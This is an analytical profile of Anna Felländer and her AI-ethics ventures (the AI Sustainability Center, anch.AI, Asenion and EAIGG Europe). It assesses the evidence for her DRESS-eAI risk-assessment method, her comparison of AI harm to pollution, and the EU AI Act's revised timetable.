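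The system helps decide who gets a place in Prepare and Match, a support programme the agency launched in 2020. It estimates a person's chance of finding work within six months and combines this estimate with how long they have been unemployed. People can be assessed as too near the labour market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the labour market. The cut-offs between these groups reflect political or administrative choices, including how much money is available, and the agency sometimes adjusts them.

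The study found the agency's explanations hard to understand. Its letters list the factors that contributed most to a decision, such as unemployment history and city of residence, but not how each one affected it. A 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year can't tell whether age helped or hurt. Software writes these explanations, and the agency tells caseworkers not to edit them. Officials in earlier studies had called the system a black box. The letters don't meet the center's definition of explainability.

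de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, studied the same system and called for managers and staff to learn more about AI. In Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, the agency lists country of birth, gender and age among the data it uses. That alone doesn't prove discrimination, and removing them might not prevent it, because other data can reveal the same information. It does make comparing error rates between groups especially important.

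The studies assess the agency's system, not the center's work. It is unclear what the center advised or whether the agency followed the advice.

### How strong is the evidence?

The two case studies show that organisations can carry out at least part of the assessment and that it can prompt them to change their governance. Felländer and colleagues also claimed that the cases demonstrate the method's "effectiveness". To support this, they would need to show that the method prevents harm, or at least finds risks that an ordinary review would miss. They had no comparison group and did not measure harm. An organisation that volunteers for an ethics assessment may also already have been planning to write an ethics policy.

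All five authors listed an affiliation with anch.AI, as the center was called by 2022, and the company used the method with clients, so they had an interest in a good result. They nevertheless declared no competing interests. The journal made its own decision to publish, but outsiders can't check the underlying data, which the authors kept private to protect the participating organisations.

They were more open about the weakness of self-reported answers. They warned of "closed feedback loops", in which the survey seems to confirm that the method works. For example, staff learn from the first scan which answers signal good practice and give more of them in the second, so the score improves even if the AI system stays the same. The database could then repeat the error on a larger scale by recommending measures that improve scores.

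Their remedy was to also collect qualitative feedback from people in the organisation. They recommended that someone independent review the answers, too, or that several people answer the same questions and compare results. Independent review would help most, because feedback from the client's own staff can have the same blind spots as the survey. The paper doesn't report the results of such checks for either case.

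Incentives are a further problem, which follows from Felländer's own economics. Because the harm falls on outsiders, an organisation has little financial reason to look for it or pay to remove it. A voluntary assessment alone doesn't change that. The paper gives reputational damage and coming regulation as reasons to act, but the harm damages an organisation's reputation only if the public finds out about it.

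Phase E is supposed to bring in outsiders, but it is the easiest phase to drop. The paper acknowledges that involving them meaningfully is hard and that the free online version of the method did not fully support this phase.

A later project by anch.AI and Jämställdhetsmyndigheten, the Swedish Gender Equality Agency, reduced the same phase to a suggestion. The agency's *AI och jämställdhet i statlig förvaltning* ("AI and gender equality in central government") describes a five-step version of the assessment, which suggests consulting the people affected in the last step. The project added survey questions on gender, such as whether the people leading development had the knowledge and authority to check for inequality.

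The project applied this version to a Tax Agency system that sorts comments on tax returns into about 50 subjects, and to a machine learning platform at Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency. The project's main purpose was learning, and it identified only risks that could arise in theory. It shows that the method can be adapted to a particular concern, but it was not an independent test because anch.AI helped run it. There appears to be no published study in which outsiders applied DRESS-eAI and checked whether the risks it found later caused harm.

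## What became of anch.AI, and what does Felländer do and argue now?

The AI Sustainability Center became a software company, anch.AI, which apparently stayed small. Fairly AI of Canada acquired it, probably in 2025. Felländer now heads the European office of the combined company, Asenion, and leads EAIGG's European arm. She still argues that AI harm is a form of pollution and that someone should be held responsible for it.

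### From think tank to software

The center began as a research and consulting think tank and switched in 2021 to building a risk assessment platform for businesses, according to AI Magazine's *anch.AI*. It changed its name to anch.AI between August 2021 and late January 2022. The researchers did not join the software business. According to Silicon Canals, they planned to continue in a separate Research Institute for Sustainable AI under Ricardo Vinuesa, who had co-designed the study of AI and the Sustainable Development Goals.

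*anch.AI*, an entry in Tech.eu's start-up funding database, dates the company's seed round (an early sale of shares to investors) to 27 January 2022. Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV), a Californian venture capital firm, led the $2.1 million round. Terrain Invest, Magnus Rausing, Kent Janér and Fredrik Andersson also took part.

The platform let clients run the center's risk assessment themselves. According to Benhamou Global Ventures' *Anch.ai Nabs $2.1M to Accelerate Ethical AI Governance*, a repost of a VentureBeat report, a business team assessed its own AI project, and the software predicted the likely harms and recommended countermeasures. If the risk of discrimination was high, the software guided the user to a tool for examining fairness.

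In January anch.AI was offering the platform by subscription. On 22 March it made the platform free to any organisation (SiliconANGLE, *Anch.AI launches free Ethical Governance Platform*, 2022). Felländer had told VentureBeat that more users would mean "continuous expansion of the engine", so the company probably valued free users for their data.

The company reported more than 20 client organisations in January and 20 in March, including drug, retail and telecoms companies and Nordic government agencies. Some had been clients since the consulting years, so the count is poor evidence that the software was selling. Göran Sundin, an AI strategist at the Swedish Tax Agency, called anch.AI "a trusted partner of three years" in March 2022, which means that relationship began in about 2019.

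Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that most organisations were still experimenting with AI, and that many ignored its legal and ethical risks because they were struggling to get it into use at all. He saw potential for platforms like anch.AI if companies made ethical AI a priority, which was far from certain in 2022.

### How large did the company get?

Felländer told VentureBeat that anch.AI wanted customers in the EU and North America to see it as the leading company in its field by the end of 2022. She argued that rivals looked at AI mostly from the technical side and missed the legal and business risks. The article named Fiddler AI, Credo AI and Aporia as rivals.

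There is no sign that anch.AI reached this goal. Dealroom, a start-up database, estimated the company's revenue at under $1 million in 2022 and in 2023, and its value at €8–11 million in January 2022, according to Madri+d's *Anch.ai*. Tech.eu lists no investment after the seed round.

Other figures are less reliable. Crustdata's *About Anch.ai* lists five employees in about August 2024, but its senior staff include "John Doe" and "Jane Smith", apparently placeholder names. GetLatka's *How anch.AI grew anch.AI to $220K revenue* lists $220,000 in revenue and a team of two for 2025, but $0 in funding. Its $660,000 valuation is exactly three times revenue, so it probably comes from a formula. These figures all suggest a very small company, but they are no substitute for filed accounts.

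anch.AI seems to have fallen furthest short of its goal in North America. When Fairly AI bought the company, the announcement still described anch.AI's clients as leading organisations "in the Nordics".

Timing probably explains part of the shortfall. Felländer predicted "exploding demand" as the EU's AI law, which she expected in 2024, came closer. The EU did publish the AI Act in July 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems still don't apply, so a company could put off buying compliance software in 2022 without breaking them.

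### The sale to Fairly AI

The companies announced the deal in Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*. The release is undated but probably from 2025, since it dates anch.AI's framework to 2016 and mentions the company's nine years of work on it. The name Asenion refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his "Three laws of robotics". David Van Bruwaene became chief executive, and Felländer became "co-founder and President Fairly AI Europe". The companies did not disclose a price.

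anch.AI contributed to the combined product its assessments of legal and ethical risks in organisations and their planned uses of AI. Fairly AI added automated "test agents" that check a model for fairness, privacy and security, and a language model that checks compliance with the AI Act and with standards such as ISO 42001.

This combination could fill a gap in DRESS-eAI, which relies on staff to report whether they have tested a model and does not test it itself. If a team says it has compared error rates between men and women, Fairly AI's software could in principle run the comparison to check that answer. The release includes no example of the two being used together.

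Its numbers should also be read with caution. The founders had "jointly" assessed over 300 AI models, but there is no separate figure for each company, and an assessment could be anything from a questionnaire to a full technical test. Fion Lee-Madan, another co-founder, said that companies using Asenion could get up to 45% more AI models into production. A footnote attributes that figure to a study by the research firm Gartner on governance of generative AI, so Asenion didn't measure it among its own customers.

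Little is public about Asenion's position in late 2026. Populer's *Asenion*, a directory entry, places its headquarters in Kitchener, Ontario. IBM leads the market in Gartner's 2026 ranking of AI governance platforms, as described by OneTrust, one of the vendors. The "visionaries" and "niche players" include small specialists such as Credo AI, Monitaur and the Finnish company Saidot, but not Asenion. Absence from such a ranking is weak evidence about quality, but it suggests that Asenion is not yet among the better-known vendors.

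### Head of EAIGG Europe

Felländer's second, newer role is head of EAIGG in Europe. She announced her appointment and EAIGG's European launch on 8 May 2026, in a keynote at the SIME Conference in Stockholm. EAIGG also named a head for Japan and planned courses on AI leadership for board members, senior executives and policymakers. "Leaders need practical frameworks to move from experimentation to scalable, trusted adoption," Felländer said.

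EAIGG's founder, Anik Bose, is a managing partner at BGV, the firm that led anch.AI's seed round. His biography from the business school INSEAD, *Anik Bose*, describes EAIGG as a nonprofit community of more than 5,500 AI practitioners and lists Fiddler AI, one of anch.AI's rivals in 2022, among his investments.

Felländer spoke at the group's launch event, held with Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV) in April 2022, according to BGV's *Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG) announces Formal Launch*. One of her backers founded the group, so her appointment is weak evidence of how people outside that circle rate her work. Investors often find new roles for founders they know, and there is nothing improper in that.

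### AI harm as pollution

Felländer's main argument is a comparison between AI and a polluting factory. The fullest versions are in The Org's profile and in an interview with the Swedish legal publisher Norstedts Juridik, from before the AI Act's adoption in 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has negative externalities, such as discrimination, lost privacy and lost autonomy.
2. Companies that pollute air or water face angry consumers and penalties from regulators. Technology companies have largely escaped both, because people can't see how AI uses their data and regulators struggle to apply the rules to it.
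3. People can't easily opt out either. When Facebook makes mistakes, she said, consumers have no alternative.
4. The law lags behind the technology, so organisations must take responsibility for the AI they use.

In a later, undated interview, Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, she said that the "large tech giants" were still not taking accountability.

A biased hiring tool shows where the comparison works. Suppose 50 men and 50 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job, and the employer buys software to choose ten for interview. A fair tool would choose about five of each, but this one chooses eight men and two women. The rejected women had no part in the sale of the software, so the harm falls on outsiders. Each woman sees only her own rejection, so she can't tell that the tool favours men.

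Her Facebook example fits less well. Facebook users are parties to the transaction, so harm to them comes mainly from poor information and weak competition. Better disclosure or more competitors might help them, but would not help the job applicants, who never chose the software.

The hiring case also weakens the claim that nobody is accountable. EU law already bans sex discrimination in hiring, so the employer is legally accountable, but proving bias is difficult because it requires data on all 100 applicants. TBTech's *Creating sustainable, trustworthy AI* reported a similar example from a 2021 talk by Felländer, in which an automated system grants credit to a man but refuses a woman with the same score.

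A deeper difference from pollution is that the hiring tool harms some people while benefiting others. A factory that poisons a river makes people worse off without giving anyone else clean water. In the hiring example, three women lose interviews and three men gain them, and the employer still meets ten qualified candidates, so adding up gains and losses would show almost no net loss. The objection to the tool is that it treats people unequally. That is a claim about rights, which the idea of an externality can't support on its own. Felländer's method, DRESS-eAI, ties its list of harms to human rights, so it accounts for this objection better than her slogan does.

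The polluter is also harder to identify. Felländer blames large technology companies, but her remedy depends mostly on action by the organisations that use AI. In the hiring case, the bias might come from the software company, the employer's settings or the records of managers' past decisions used to train the model.

Ioannis Ioannou, who teaches strategy at London Business School, calls this the attribution problem. In the school's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, he writes that environmental harm can be traced from factory to river to town, while technology's harms come from millions of separate decisions. They are also less visible than smog or an oil slick. He adds that carbon emissions are purely bad, whereas one AI system can do great good and serious damage at once.

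This last contrast is only partly right. A factory also makes useful goods, and bias in a hiring tool is as unwanted as factory smoke, so a company can try to remove the bias and keep the tool. Ioannou's point is stronger for lost jobs. If AI does the work of junior consultants, the saving and the harm come from the same change, so a company can't remove the harm and keep the saving.

### Why would a company pay to prevent it?

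The employer in the hiring example has little reason to pay for an audit, because the biased tool costs it almost nothing. Similarly, Ioannou writes that companies adopted environmental reporting under pressure from regulators, not out of goodwill.

Felländer replies that trust is a competitive advantage. In a slide deck, *Innovation humans can trust*, anch.AI promises chief executives an edge through the trust of clients and stakeholders. Bose made the same case to start-ups in *The Role of Ethics When Investing in AI* (2022), arguing that building ethics into a product can speed up its adoption by reducing risks around bias, explainability and data privacy.

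This works when the people who might be harmed are also the customers and can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers loses their business, and may lose more if the refusals become public. It works badly for the hiring tool, because the software company's customer is the employer and the applicants can't take their business elsewhere. Customers can also reward companies that only appear careful, unless someone independent checks.

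The other half of her reply is that the law, through fines and mandatory checks, gives employers a reason to care about applicants even if applicants have no market power. The slide deck likewise offers to help compliance teams avoid AI Act penalties of "up to 7% of revenue". That ceiling applies to banned uses of AI. The ceiling is 3% for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools.

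The legal half is more convincing, but it is also where Felländer's commercial interest is greatest, because her services become more valuable as the law gets stricter and companies worry more about breaking it. When she says in Benhamou Global Ventures' *A European Perspective on Enterprise AI Risk* that all organisations need an "ethical filter" on their AI, she is also describing her product. That is a reason to look for support from people who don't profit from compliance, though it doesn't make her wrong, and she was making the argument before the EU had proposed the Act.

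### The AI Act and innovation

Felländer has long presented EU regulation as good for European business. In her 2021 talk, she said it would give the region's organisations a competitive edge, according to TBTech. When Asenion launched, she said its fast route to compliance would "strengthen EU competitive power". She told Hyperight that the Act "will not hamper innovation" or slow AI adoption, and that "with AI Governance support" it was guiding companies towards stronger business models.

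That condition matters because governance support costs money, and a large bank can afford it more easily than a start-up with ten employees. At the launch, Felländer promised prices that were "not only for the few", but the announcement didn't list any.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued in September that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She was writing about the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that EU institutions had presented as simplification. She considered the changes more cosmetic than real and thought Brussels had only gained time.

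The amendments did change the timetable. The Council of the EU adopted them on 29 June 2026, and European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms the first date, which is 16 months later than the original. The amendments were in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also banned more uses of AI and widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. The wider legal basis could help with the hiring example, because an employer can't compare results for different groups without knowing who belongs to them.

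Nobody can yet test Felländer's prediction where it matters most, because a company selling hiring software in the EU doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. Any effect so far comes from preparing for those duties or from uncertainty about the dates. The delay also postpones the demand her business depends on.

*Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, a study on the website of the German research centre DFKI, partly supports her argument. It finds that early exposure to the Act gives European firms a "first-mover" advantage as suppliers of trustworthy AI, but warns that regulation alone won't secure market dominance, which also depends on investment, talent and a unified European market.

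### European models and Nordic values

In the Hyperight interview, given after Asenion was formed, Felländer said she wants Europe to achieve "AI sovereignty", broadly the ability to develop and run AI on its own terms. She proposes large-scale investment, starting with small, open models, which she thinks would protect the public interest and encourage innovation.

Small models are cheaper to train and run, and outsiders can inspect an open model more easily than a closed one. But once developers release a model for anyone to download, they have little control over its use, which makes accountability harder. In the interview, Felländer doesn't address this tension, say how much Europe should spend, or specify which tasks small models could handle. Her own position shows how hard independence is. Her company has its headquarters in Canada, its Swedish predecessor's lead investor was Californian,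 and she named Perplexity, an American AI search service, as the tool she couldn't live without.

She also expects "Responsible AI Governance based on Nordic Values" to shape the region more than any other trend in AI because, she says, the Nordic countries have experience of combining values with sustainable business. She doesn't specify the values, so the claim is hard to test. Sweden's record is mixed, since its Public Employment Service has sent job seekers automated explanations they could not easily understand.

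Felländer wants AI to help with the environmental crisis, disease and poverty instead of "adding another gaming or shopping experience". She expects people to value human intuition and connection more as they learn where AI falls short.

She does not appear to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The closest she came was asking, at the end of the same interview, "Do we guide AI, or will it be the other way around?" She did not elaborate, and she could equally have meant everyday dependence on AI.
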